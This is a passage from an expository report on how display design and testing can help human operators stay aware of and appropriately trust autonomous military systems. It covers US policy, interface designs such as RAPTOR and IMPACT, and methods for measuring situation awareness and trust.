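Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the rule for US weapons. It replaced the 2012 version and still requires an understandable interface and clear controls, but feedback on system status must now be "transparent" instead of "traceable". The 2023 text also adds that an interface can be made understandable by, for example, clearly indicating which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. The tactical director in the second Patriot shootdown of 2003 needed that indication before ordering the launchers to ready.

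In SAT terms, these demands are mostly for Level 1. The interface clause does not mention reasons or predictions. Another clause calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those people might be engineers or investigators rather than the operator on duty. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the four search aircraft if they carry no weapons. This is a large gap because an unarmed aircraft can still collide with a helicopter or report a false target to someone who is armed.

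The directive's wording may have changed since. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update it, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon was still working on the update in July. The paper argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. If the Pentagon agreed, the interface rules could apply to planning software as well as the controls of individual vehicles.

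*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, explains the directive's current categories. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets on its own once activated, and an operator-supervised one does this while a person can intervene. The same hardware can fall into different categories. Anduril, an American defence company, marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator made the final decision on each engagement. An operator moving between units would need the display to show which arrangement was in force.

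The article also describes a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives. The operator approved the formation as a target, but it is unclear whether that approval covers each tank the swarm finds afterwards. If the display marked each tank "approved target", it would hide this question from the operator, the only person who could answer it. The display would need to show what the operator approved, when, and how the software matched each tank to the original formation.

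Congress may add to these requirements. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026 would require human supervision, a means of intervening, and a fail-safe that allows manual control. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would also require "adequate monitoring data" for controllers and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Such records would help investigators after an error, but an operator needs to see the logic while there is still time to act. The bill would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that systems work as expected, although the proposed budget would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

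United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced an agreed international standard for an operator's screen. A group of governmental experts has discussed these weapons for about a decade and was still negotiating draft text in 2025, although the UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon.

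### From a demand to a test

A test team cannot pass or fail a display on words like "transparent" and "adequate", though they are reasonable in a policy. The Department of Defense directive makes senior officials responsible for "concrete, testable requirements" for the non-AI parts of these systems and, separately, for carrying out the department's ethical principles for AI. A testable requirement for a display would state who is using it, in what situation, what they must be able to do, how quickly, and how often they must succeed.

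The time limit should come from the mission. Aircraft 3 will reach the helicopter corridor 240 seconds after its turn. If the operator needs 50 seconds to choose a response and 30 to enter a new route, and the aircraft needs 40 to receive the order and turn, 120 seconds remain for noticing and understanding the problem. If a warning on Aircraft 1 can occupy the operator for up to 90 of those seconds, only 30 remain. The display should therefore let the operator understand the situation within 30 seconds of first looking at it.

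The same arithmetic can show that no display will be enough. If a Patriot crew cannot identify a track in the roughly 15 seconds available to veto an automatic launch, the remedy must be to change either what the system may do without approval or what the crew decides before the track appears.

The table gives possible tests for an operator of four aircraft. The numbers are examples, and a real programme would derive its own.

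| Vague demand | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Supports awareness | Within 20 seconds of being asked, the operator can name each aircraft's current task and next action |
| Gives feedback on system status | Within 15 seconds of a sensor or data link failing, the operator can point out which information on the screen is no longer reliable |
| Explains its reasoning | The operator can name the signal that caused a detour and the constraint that ruled out the main alternative |
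| Supports projection | The operator can say which aircraft will run into a conflict first, and when, to within 30 seconds |
| Has clear controls | The operator can redirect the right aircraft within 30 seconds without sending an order to another |
| Supports appropriate trust | The operator leaves at least 90% of correct detours alone and overrules at least 80% of wrong ones |

The test for trust needs both the percentage of correct detours that the operator accepts and the percentage of incorrect ones that the operator overrules. Suppose that 90 of every 100 detours are correct. An operator who accepts all of them is right 90% of the time but catches no errors. An operator who overrules all of them catches all ten errors but reverses 90 good decisions. The first operator would score higher on agreement or accuracy alone, and could do so without looking at the screen.

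Strictly, this tests reliance, so a programme would have to measure trust separately. If the receiver's record is worse near a port than over open country, the programme could require that operators rate it as less trustworthy there. High ratings in both places would suggest poorly calibrated trust, even if the operators made no mistakes that day.

Someone also has to decide how to balance the two percentages, because catching more wrong detours usually means questioning more correct ones. The right balance depends on whether commanders would rather risk an aircraft or leave part of the coast unsearched, so designers should not set it by default. Designers should also check that correct and wrong detours look different in the data. If the receiver produces identical output for a ship and an air-defence radar, and no other source is available, operators can only guess, and no display could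 meet the requirement.

The higher the required success rate, the more testing a programme needs. To show with 95% confidence that operators succeed more than 90% of the time, a test team needs at least 29 independent trials without a failure, because operators with a true success rate of 90% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 29 times in a row. Showing a success rate above 95% takes at least 59 such trials. Requirements for rare, dangerous events therefore become expensive to verify with human participants.

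### How much information is enough?

One objection to the SAT model is that it lists kinds of content without limiting their amount. Almost any fact about Aircraft 3 would fit into one of the levels, so a contractor could cover the screen with text and still say the display followed the model. Barnes and colleagues report that in experiments with a simulated convoy, short explanations reduced misuse, but superfluous information made performance worse. With the supply robot, adding information about uncertainty to the other three kinds of content brought no further benefit.

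Defenders of the model can reply that the task should determine how much information the display shows, and that the model only classifies it. A designer would start with what the operator must be able to do, use the model's levels to check for missing kinds of information, and then remove items as long as operators still pass the tests. For example, if operators can name the cause of a detour from a five-word message, the display does not need a fifty-word one. The Air Force trainers' division between information in view and information on request is a sensible starting point.

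The reply is only as good as the choice of test scenarios. An indicator showing whether IFF is working would seem a waste of space in every trial where IFF works, and a designer who removed it for that reason would take away what the watch team on the *Gettysburg* lacked. Before cutting an item, a test team needs to see how operators cope without it during the failure it is meant to reveal.

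## Which display designs have been proposed, and how do they work?

The main display designs proposed for supervisors each use software to do a mental step that the operator would otherwise have to do. Suppose Aircraft 3 lacks the fuel to finish searching a stretch of coast. If the display gives this fact as a sentence or as a number beside a gauge, the operator has to work out which part of the coast will go unsearched. If the software works that out, the display can turn that part of the coast grey on the map. Each design can mislead the operator when the software gets its step wrong or lacks the data for it.

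### Limits drawn as shapes

In ecological interface design, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente set out around 1990, an analyst studies the work before anyone designs the screen. The analyst lists the system's purpose, the resources and physical laws that limit it, and its equipment, then traces how these depend on one another. In the coastal search, finding the launcher depends on covering the coast, which depends on flying time, which depends on fuel. The designer draws these dependencies as shapes so that the operator can see how close the mission is to a limit without calculating it.

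An integrated display puts into one picture the facts that an operator would otherwise combine mentally to make a single judgement. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes one that Fuchs and colleagues developed in 2014 for supervising groups of uncrewed aircraft. The map has dark shading where an aircraft has already searched, light shading where it will search, and none where its battery will not last. A yellow line marks where the aircraft could reach its next waypoint but not get home, and a red line marks where it could not reach the waypoint.

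An operator using gauges has to do arithmetic to make the same judgement. An aircraft that has 40 minutes of fuel and needs 25 to get home can search for 15 more minutes, which at 120 km/h covers 30 km of coast. If a headwind lengthens the trip home to 31 minutes, the aircraft can search only 18 km. A map whose software doesn't account for the wind would still shade 30 km, and the operator, who no longer does the calculation, would have little reason to question it. Cha and colleagues give no test results for this design.

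### The RAPTOR experiment

RAPTOR is an ecological display that covers a whole battle for the commander of a US Army battalion. Hall, Shattuck and Bennett (2012) tested it with experienced Army officers in *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control*. *Raptor* (Hall, 2009), the thesis behind the article, describes the display and the experiment in detail.

A map shows each company as an icon, with bars for its ammunition, fuel, personnel, tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. The bars shrink as the company uses up its resources, turning from green to amber below 85%, red below 70% and black below 50%. The icon takes the colour of the company's lowest resource. Another panel has a bar for each side's strength, a line between them for the difference, and a graph of how that difference has changed compared with the plan. A timeline lists each company's tasks,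 with vertical lines marking when companies must coordinate.

The comparison display imitated FBCB2, the Army's existing system, which put much of this information in text reports behind menus. To find how much fuel the battalion had, an officer had to open each company's report, note the figure and add up the total. RAPTOR calculates the total and shows it as a bar.

Sixteen officers took part, eight with each display, and all but one had served in combat in Iraq or Afghanistan. Each officer played a battalion commander in two 25-minute simulations, an attack and a raid. They filled in status reports, watched for the answers to four critical questions and chose one of three prepared courses of action.

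| Measure (average) | RAPTOR | Comparison display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct items in a status report, out of 22 | 21.5 | 11.9 |
| Time to complete the report | 198 s | 363 s |
| Critical questions answered correctly, out of 4 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Time to report an answer | 38 s | 108 s |
| Rated workload, from 1 to 7 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Times the officer consulted the printed orders | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| Time to choose a course of action | 81 s | 94 s |

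Every difference except the last was statistically significant. No officer chose a wrong course of action with either display. Each scenario had only one such decision, with written criteria for making it, and Hall suspected that it was so easy for experienced officers that it could not reveal a difference between the displays. The experiment therefore shows that RAPTOR helped officers find and report facts, but not that they made better decisions with it.

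The comparison also gave RAPTOR an advantage, because its screen showed the timeline and force comparison, while officers with the other display had to look up the equivalent information in their printed orders. The number of times they did so partly reflects where the experimenters had put the information. Bennett, one of the three investigators, had led the development of RAPTOR.

A larger limitation for supervisory control is that nothing in the battalion was autonomous. The officers commanded simulated crewed vehicles whose movements the experimenters had standardised, and they never had to judge whether a machine's plan made sense. Oil and chemical plants are closer to supervisory control of autonomous systems, because automation runs the process and people supervise it. Jamieson designed an ecological display for the petrochemical industry in 2007. Cha and colleagues report that operators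 using it performed better and diagnosed faults better than those using the existing display.

As a late addition to the experiment, Hall asked officers how accurate they thought their status reports were. Those with RAPTOR estimated 94% and achieved 98%. Those with the comparison display got about 54% of the items right but believed they had done considerably better. Hall suggested that familiarity with FBCB2 had made this second group overconfident. The question measured officers' confidence in their own answers rather than their trust in automation. The result is still a warning for designers, because officers who do not know they have missed something have no reason to look for it.

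RAPTOR could mislead a commander about anything its designers left out of the analysis. Its enemy panel counted the equipment of conventional armies, but the main weapons of insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan were rocket-propelled grenades and roadside bombs. A commander facing insurgents could see a large advantage in tanks on a panel that omitted those weapons. The officers gave the force comparison the lowest rating of any part of the display, though still 4 out of 5. Five said it took up too much space, and two thought it more useful for planning a battle than for fighting one.

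### Trends before alarms

RAPTOR's bars show a unit's current fuel level. Unless the display also shows the trend, an operator has to remember earlier readings to judge whether the level is falling too fast. Smallman and Cook (2013), in *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*, found that operators of industrial plants had the same difficulty as the uncrewed-vehicle experts they had interviewed in 2012. Both groups often had to wait for an alarm and then diagnose the fault under time pressure.

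A trend display is meant to help the operator start diagnosing a problem earlier. Suppose the engine of Aircraft 1 is at 80 °C and warming by 0.5 °C a minute, and the alarm sounds at 95 °C. At that rate, the remaining 15 °C will take 15 ÷ 0.5 = 30 minutes, and an operator who waits for the alarm loses all of that time for diagnosis.

Smallman and Cook designed the Trendicon, a small symbol that saves plant operators from having to compare readings themselves. A bar shows how far a value is above or below normal, a triangle shows which way it is moving, and a bold outline means the value is getting worse. The symbol stays grey until the value reaches an alarm limit, then turns yellow or red. An operator can scan a row of these symbols for bold outlines, then open the full graph of any value that needs attention.

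The Contextualized Trend Board is a proposed screen for a future supervisor of several missions. Each row represents a mission and shows symbols for its risk, importance and performance, a projection of where each is heading, and the available courses of action. In one example, a communications mission is losing resilience and will soon become critical. A weather symbol in the same row suggests the cause, so the supervisor does not have to search other screens for it, as Reaper pilots did after an altitude alert.

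A projection is only as accurate as the rate it is based on. If the temperature readings for Aircraft 1 fluctuate, and the true rise could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1 degree a minute, the alarm could be 15 to 50 minutes away. Some failures also have no trend to project. For example, interference created the false ballistic missile that led to the second Patriot shootdown of 2003.

Another weakness, which Smallman and Cook acknowledge, is that someone must choose the right indicators in advance. A supervisor who concentrates on a few trends will notice problems sooner if the trends are well chosen, but may notice them later than with an ordinary screen if the trends are badly chosen. The risk grows when software combines many readings into one indicator for a mission. Three healthy aircraft could keep the indicator near normal while the fourth heads into the helicopter corridor.

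The evidence for trend displays comes from related designs. In earlier experiments by Smallman and others, people looking for important changes in naval airspace after an interruption did much better with a tool that picked out and listed the changes than with a live display. They did worse with an instant replay of what they had missed than with the live display alone. Participants also underestimated how useful the list was. RAPTOR has a replay control too, but Hall's experiment did not test it separately, so it may not have contributed to the officers' good performance.

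Smallman and Cook report no experiment comparing operators' performance on the Trendicon or the Trend Board with their performance on an existing display. In 2013 they were still refining the Trend Board with military experts.

### Calling a play

Ecological and trend displays mainly help an operator monitor the system, while a play-calling interface also changes how the operator gives orders. As in American football, a "play" is a named tactic that everyone has agreed on beforehand, so one short call can direct several players.

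The best-known example is IMPACT, a control station that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners developed for one person supervising a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes an operator defending a military base with a dozen vehicles. The vehicles were simulated, but the software that assigned them and planned their routes was real.

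Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022), in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, explain how a play works. An operator who wants to look at a building calls "air surveillance" and gives the location. One program recommends an aircraft after comparing travel times and fuel, another plans a route around no-fly zones, and a third warns the operator if the aircraft will be late. The map shows the route and the aircraft in that play's colour. The operator can also specify more details, such as a particular vehicle or sensor.

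With a play, the operator does not have to compare every vehicle or draw a route. Monitoring is also easier, because each vehicle's behaviour has a stated purpose. If Aircraft 3 had turned inland as part of a play labelled "avoid threat", the operator would have known at a glance that the turn was not a fault.

However, an operator who sees only a play's familiar name and a plausible route on the map may not notice that the plan is unsuitable. The operator may take "air surveillance" to mean watching a building from a distance, while the planner sends the aircraft directly overhead and alerts the people inside. The planner may also lack information that the operator has, such as that fog has made a camera useless. Cummings, How and colleagues point out in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that automated planners are faster than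 people at assigning vehicles and planning paths but can be brittle in unforeseen situations.

*Interface Design for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles* (2017), a dissertation, reports the most direct test of IMPACT's interface. Eight participants each completed four hour-long trials with twelve simulated vehicles, using both the IMPACT interface and a baseline interface at two levels of mission complexity. They performed better with IMPACT and preferred it. The sample was small, however, and because the experiment compared whole interfaces and IMPACT's design also applied ecological principles, the result cannot show how much of the benefit came from the plays. In other IMPACT experiments, operators chose between two recommended plans with varying amounts of explanation.

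Operators also need to keep track of which plays they have called and why. IMPACT's Task Manager lists tasks by priority. Frost and colleagues had 24 participants rate it after working in pairs, half with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. The participants gave it 4.4 out of 5 for showing which steps to take, but they had no other design to compare it with. They complained that they had to open each task to see its progress and that it was hard to tell which play belonged to which task.

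The redesigned version puts a segmented progress bar under each task and gives a task and its plays the same colour. Frost and colleagues expected it to improve performance but had not yet tested it. In *Interface Design to Support Transfer of Tactical Control (ToTC) in Distributed Teams*, Oldham, Ruff and colleagues (2024) later assessed the usability of screens for handing vehicles from one operator to another. The meaning of a play matters more in such a handover because the person receiving the vehicle did not call the play.

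### Managing a mission from a fighter cockpit

An IMPACT operator sits at a desk with four monitors, but a fighter pilot in charge of several uncrewed aircraft has less space and must also fly the fighter. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) presents a display for such pilots from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). In this concept, planning software proposes what every aircraft should do. The pilot supervises the plan and, if a problem arises, chooses between alternatives or changes one of them.

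The screen has a map, a summary of the plan and a panel for details. Three bars in the summary show the expected success of the mission, how well the plan meets its objectives, and risk. Icons beneath the bars cover topics such as timing, resources and danger to the uncrewed aircraft. Everything is white or grey while the plan is within its limits, and problems turn yellow or red. The pilot can select the timing icon to open a timeline of each uncrewed aircraft's tasks.

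This arrangement is a compromise between two older ideas. A fully ecological display keeps every level of information in view, while a "dark" display shows only what has gone wrong. Ernst and colleagues keep the three most general levels visible and let the pilot open details such as engine status or weapon performance when needed.

The summary saves the pilot from checking each aircraft's tasks to find out whether the mission can still succeed. In one example, eight uncrewed aircraft are about to attack an airfield when a surface-to-air missile system appears near the runway. The risk icon for the aircraft turns red, and the software offers two new plans. The bars and icons for the new plans appear next to those for the current plan, and the map shows their routes in blue and brown so the pilot can compare them.

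The timeline shows when each aircraft will reach its target, so the operator doesn't have to work this out from moving symbols. If one aircraft has to jam a radar before another flies past it, two bars on the timeline show whether the jamming starts early enough. But the bars have sharp edges even when the times are uncertain. If either aircraft could be two minutes early or late, a one-minute gap between the bars gives little assurance that the jamming will start in time.

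The percentages in the summary need similar caution. Ernst and colleagues show a plan with 60% compliance with objectives, 80% risk and 40% expected success. They say that compliance and risk together produce the expected success, but do not give a formula. The numbers would fit a simple average of 60% compliance and 20% safety (100% minus the risk). If the software worked that way, a plan with 80% compliance and 100% risk would also score 40%, even though a commander would see it as a very different choice. A pilot could also reasonably take "40% success" to mean that the plan would work four times in ten, but an average of two scores would not show that.

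German Air Force pilots have discussed this display in a workshop but have not yet flown simulated missions with it. *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) reports that the pilots liked the layout and that the bars and icons made sense to them. They found the risk information too detailed and wanted more on the map. They disliked the text-based task schedule and asked for a more schematic, map-based view. The workshop did not compare the display with a baseline or measure performance.

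The Army officers who used RAPTOR, by contrast, rated its timeline 4.5 out of 5. This may be because Army staffs already plan battles with a similar chart, which has units down the side and time along the top. Both findings are opinions, and neither shows whether a timeline helps people notice that two tasks will clash.

The German pilots also preferred to give orders by setting a no-fly zone, or a rule such as keeping half the uncrewed aircraft within a certain distance of their own, and letting the software work out the routes. When they changed a plan, they wanted to adjust its level of risk or put tasks ahead of timing. Cha and colleagues describe a robot-planning interface by Shaikh and Goodrich (2017) that works in a similar way. The user mixes red, green and blue on a palette to set how much the route should favour speed, stealth or safety. Users found the palette more appealing and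 easier to use than the alternatives, but the study measured their preferences and not the quality of the routes they chose.

Ernst and colleagues have better evidence for their colour-coded icons than for the plan summary. In earlier simulations, airline and drone pilots using similar displays accurately identified abnormal system states and rated the displays as clear. However, identifying faults is easier to score than choosing between a risky plan and a slow one.

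A more demanding test is feasible. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich (2019) announced simulator trials of its own software for fighter pilots working with uncrewed aircraft, with two German Air Force pilots in each of four weeks. Each pilot had about a day and a half of instruction and then flew five full missions. The announcement contains no results because it was made as the trials began. Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues plan to revise the DLR display and test it in a high-fidelity flight simulator. *Nascent Design Principles for Human-Machine Interfaces in Airborne Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (Huttner and Siemon, June 2026) gives general principles for cockpits used in this kind of teaming, which designers still have to build into displays and evaluate with operational pilots.

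## How can a test show that awareness and appropriate trust were preserved?

Operational tests, in which service members try out a system under realistic conditions, often have to show that the system maintains or improves their situation awareness. According to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), test teams have no standard method for measuring this, and the quality of their measurements varies. A lenient test could just ask operators whether they felt well informed. The Army officers who used the comparison display in the RAPTOR experiment might have passed such a test, because they overestimated the accuracy of their status reports.

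*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 earlier reviews covering more than 477 studies and counted 38 tools for measuring awareness. Most of the tools had little evidence to support them. The best-supported ones ask operators questions that have right and wrong answers.

### Questions with the simulation frozen

The most thoroughly tested tool is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley devised. The experimenter stops the simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays and questions the operator about the situation. Someone with full knowledge of the scenario then marks the answers. If the experimenter froze the coastal search one minute after Aircraft 3 turned inland, the questions might include these:

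| Level of awareness | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which aircraft are off their planned routes? | Aircraft 3 |
| Comprehension | Which threats is the software avoiding? | A suspected air-defence radar |
| Projection | Which aircraft will next come into conflict with other traffic, and when? | Aircraft 3, in about three minutes |

Moens and colleagues recommend two or three freezes per scenario at random times, with none in the first three minutes. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. They also advise against combining the answers into one score. An operator who gets 11 of 12 questions right scores 92%, but that score doesn't show whether the wrong answer was about the helicopters.

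Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, examined 243 studies and found SAGAT highly sensitive. It detected the difference in awareness that researchers expected in 94% of the studies that followed the intended procedure and about 86% of all those that used it. These figures probably overstate its sensitivity, since journals are less likely to publish studies that find no difference. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because every study that found no difference was counted as a failure of SAGAT, even though some of the displays may not have affected awareness. Moens and colleagues note that all their evidence for SAGAT's validity came from Endsley's own reviews, though these cover work by many other researchers.

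SAGAT's most obvious weakness is that it requires freezing the task, which is impossible in real flight. The questions may also change what they measure, because an operator asked about conflicts with other traffic may start looking for them when the simulation resumes. Endsley found no sign that the freezes harmed performance, but that does not show that they leave awareness unchanged. The results also depend on experts' judgement about which questions to ask. If no question covers whether IFF is working, a crew like that of the *Gettysburg* could score well.

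Because SAGAT hides the screen during questions, it could also undervalue a display that makes facts easy to look up. A supervisor may not remember how much fuel Aircraft 2 has but may be able to find the figure in a second. SAGAT would count that as a gap in awareness.

### Timed questions, self-ratings and gaze

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the display visible. The experimenter asks one question at a time and records how quickly and accurately the operator answers. A quick answer suggests that the operator already knew the fact or knew where to find it. The method suits, for example, a requirement that the operator name each aircraft's current task within 20 seconds of being asked.

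SPAM's weakness is that answering its questions becomes another task. Operators may postpone a question until they are less busy, so the method can miss the moments when awareness is worst. A slow answer may also reflect high workload rather than poor awareness. Moens and colleagues report that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in six of the 15 studies that measured these effects, while SAGAT did so in none of 11. SPAM also detected expected differences in only 64% of studies.

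Self-rating is an easier way to measure situation awareness. With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators fill in rating scales after a trial. In the short form, they rate the demands on their attention, the attention they had available and their understanding of the situation. The score is understanding plus available attention, minus demand. Two of the three ratings are about attention, which may help explain why SART scores correlate with workload ratings.

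Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. SART seems to measure how confident people are in their awareness, and a good or bad outcome can affect the ratings they give afterwards. Confidence is still worth recording, but a test team that used SART alone could easily prefer the display that made operators overconfident.

Eye tracking records where operators look without interrupting them. For example, it can show that an operator first looked at Aircraft 3 about 40 seconds after it turned. In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed studies that compared such recordings with direct measures of awareness. Of ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant, four found a significant correlation with at least one gaze measure. Lighting, glasses, workload and emotion can affect the recordings.

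Gaze is mainly evidence of perception, because people can look at something without understanding it. An eye tracker would have shown that the *Gettysburg* operators looked at the tag "unknown", but not that they wrongly believed IFF was working. Gaze is most useful for ruling out perception, since an operator who never looked at a warning probably did not read it.

### Is situation awareness too loose an idea to measure?

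Some researchers doubt that situation awareness is a distinct thing to measure. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that human-factors research relies on everyday ideas presented as scientific concepts. Their main example is complacency about automation, but both critics and defenders have applied the argument to situation awareness.

Dekker and Hollnagel criticize concepts such as situation awareness on three grounds. The concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a large notion into specifics that researchers can measure, they cannot be proved wrong, and researchers stretch them to cover situations they were never meant to explain. For example, if an investigator says that an operator missed Aircraft 3's turn because of lost situation awareness, and the only evidence for the loss is that the operator missed the turn, the explanation is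 circular. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study what people do than infer their mental states.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending situation awareness, workload and trust. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and self-report. They also argued that the three are distinct from performance and that claims about them are falsifiable.

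The reply to the charge of circularity is convincing for methods like SAGAT. If the experimenter freezes the simulation before the helicopters come near, the operator's answer is right or wrong regardless of what happens next. The test can therefore show that a designer was wrong to predict that a new map would help operators foresee conflicts. The charge is stronger when people infer awareness from an accident.

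Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, describes how investigators and courts judge awareness after an accident. In one case, a coroner found that the crew of an American jet had lost situational awareness when they bombed the wrong place in Afghanistan in 2007, killing three British soldiers. Dekker objects that such a verdict records only the difference between what the crew knew then and what the investigator knows now. It can also shift blame from failed equipment to the operator.

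The same objection applies to the finding that the *Gettysburg*'s commanding officer had low situation awareness. A designer can use that finding only after learning which facts the officer lacked, such as that IFF was down, and whether any screen showed them.

Another criticism is that one person's knowledge may be the wrong thing to test. In the Tornado shootdown of 2003, a SAGAT test of the Patriot crew alone would have shown what the crew did not know, but not why the information never reached them. *Situation awareness measurement*, by Salmon and colleagues, cites the same shootdown in a review of measures for military command and control, and concludes that no valid and reliable technique for that setting had yet emerged. Moens and colleagues still found few tools for measuring awareness across a whole system of people and machines.

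### How well awareness predicts performance

If situation awareness is a useful idea, people who have more of it should usually perform better. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, defend the idea by citing Endsley's meta-analysis, in which awareness predicted performance in 89% of studies using objective measures, with an average correlation of 0.46.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had already challenged those figures in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. Most of them worked for the US Army's research laboratory. They found that Endsley had counted a study as a full success if it contained at least one statistically significant positive correlation, no matter how many other correlations it reported. The average also excluded correlations that were not at least marginally significant.

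If one significant correlation is enough to count a study as a success, success is likely even when the link is modest. The typical study had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, each result has about a 41% chance of reaching significance, and the chance that at least one of three independent results does so is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79%. Even with no true link, a study reporting ten independent correlations would have a 40% chance of at least one false success.

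Bakdash and colleagues reanalysed 38 of the 46 papers, using all 241 correlations those papers reported. The average correlation between awareness and performance fell from 0.46 to 0.29, so differences in awareness statistically account for about 8% of the variation in performance instead of 21%.

Endsley's justification was that not all awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. This is reasonable, since knowing how much fuel Aircraft 2 has should not help an operator identify a radar. But researchers need to decide which pairs of awareness and performance measures are relevant before they see the results, because picking out the significant ones afterwards almost guarantees a strong correlation. The lower estimate is therefore more credible, although ten of the papers treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. *Antecedents and outcome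 of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance.

Because the link is moderate, a test team has to measure both. RAPTOR improved officers' reports but not their choice of action, so a test that followed Dekker and Hollnagel's advice and measured only that choice would have missed the display's benefit.

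A test also needs to measure workload separately. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated uncrewed vehicles on an inspection task, and their awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. A display that passes a test on a quiet mission may therefore fail on a busy one.

### Questionnaires and behaviour as measures of trust

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Early studies by Lee and Moray used two or four questions. A widely used checklist by Jian and colleagues from 2000 has 12 items on trust and distrust. A 2020 questionnaire by Wojton and colleagues has nine items, which separate how well people understand a system from how well they think it performs.

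Most questionnaires are given at the end of a trial or session, when the operator's trust may already have changed. Suppose an operator trusted Aircraft 3 for 20 minutes, then lost confidence after a false radar warning. A single rating at the end would mostly reflect the loss or blend the two periods, so it could not show whether trust fell at the right moment.

Throughout a test, the team can count how often operators accept advice, check it first or reject it without reading it. These counts measure reliance, which can change with workload even when trust stays the same.

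### A trust rating during the mission

Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, tested a way of recording trust and behaviour at the same time. Their Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS) is a rating from 1 (no trust in the system's recommendations) to 5 (total trust). Participants could press one of three keys at any time to raise the rating, lower it or leave it unchanged, and a flashing prompt reminded them at intervals.

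The experimenters analysed data from 28 adults, 11 of whom had served in the military and five of whom had piloted uncrewed aircraft or operated their sensors. In a simulation, the participants used drones to find survivors of a tornado in Houston and bring them supplies. Each person completed four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight.

The system had limited autonomy. It recommended delivery routes, but participants set the drones' waypoints themselves. The experimenters switched the recommendations between good and poor every three minutes without telling the participants. A poor recommendation might send a drone through smoke or outside the search area.

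Participants read 81% of the 841 sets of recommendations before deciding. They rejected 96 sets unread and accepted 23 unread. They accepted sets unread more often when their latest trust rating was higher, but the overall relationship between ratings and behaviour was fairly weak, though statistically significant. The statistical test treated 749 responses from 28 people as independent, which probably made the result look more certain than it was.

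The ratings were slightly higher when the advice was better, as they should be. During the first three minutes of a mission, they averaged 2.98 on a five-point scale when the recommendations were good and 2.66 when they were poor. Participants who began a mission with poor recommendations also rejected more of the good ones throughout the mission. Only 15 of the 28 participants reported noticing that the quality varied.

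Doubling the number of drones and roughly doubling the search area reduced the share of survivors found from 91% to 83% but did not affect trust. Because both changed together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of supervising more drones from that of searching more ground. Hartzler and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between trust ratings and mission success.

CONS has practical drawbacks. Participants often ignored the prompt until a researcher reminded them, so some ratings may have been out of date, and the reminders added work. The recommendations could also go out of date, because the system calculated each route from the drone's position at that moment. A participant who accepted a route later sent the drone back to that position before it followed the route, so rejecting a "good" recommendation could be sensible. A 2025 simulator study has since reused the scale.

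The experiment suggests that people can report their trust during a mission and that their reports are somewhat related to what they do, but it does not show that higher ratings are better. Aircraft 3's receiver is often wrong near a busy port, so operators who rate it 4.2 over open country and 2.4 near the port have better-calibrated trust than operators who rate it 4.5 everywhere.

### Separating good judgement from willingness to accept

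A test of reliance has a similar problem, because an operator can accept a great deal of good advice simply by accepting everything. Signal detection theory, which researchers originally developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, offers a way to separate an operator's ability to tell right advice from wrong from a general willingness to accept it. It starts with two rates:

- The hit rate, H, is the share of right advice that the operator accepts.
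- The false-acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts.

Two further numbers combine them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

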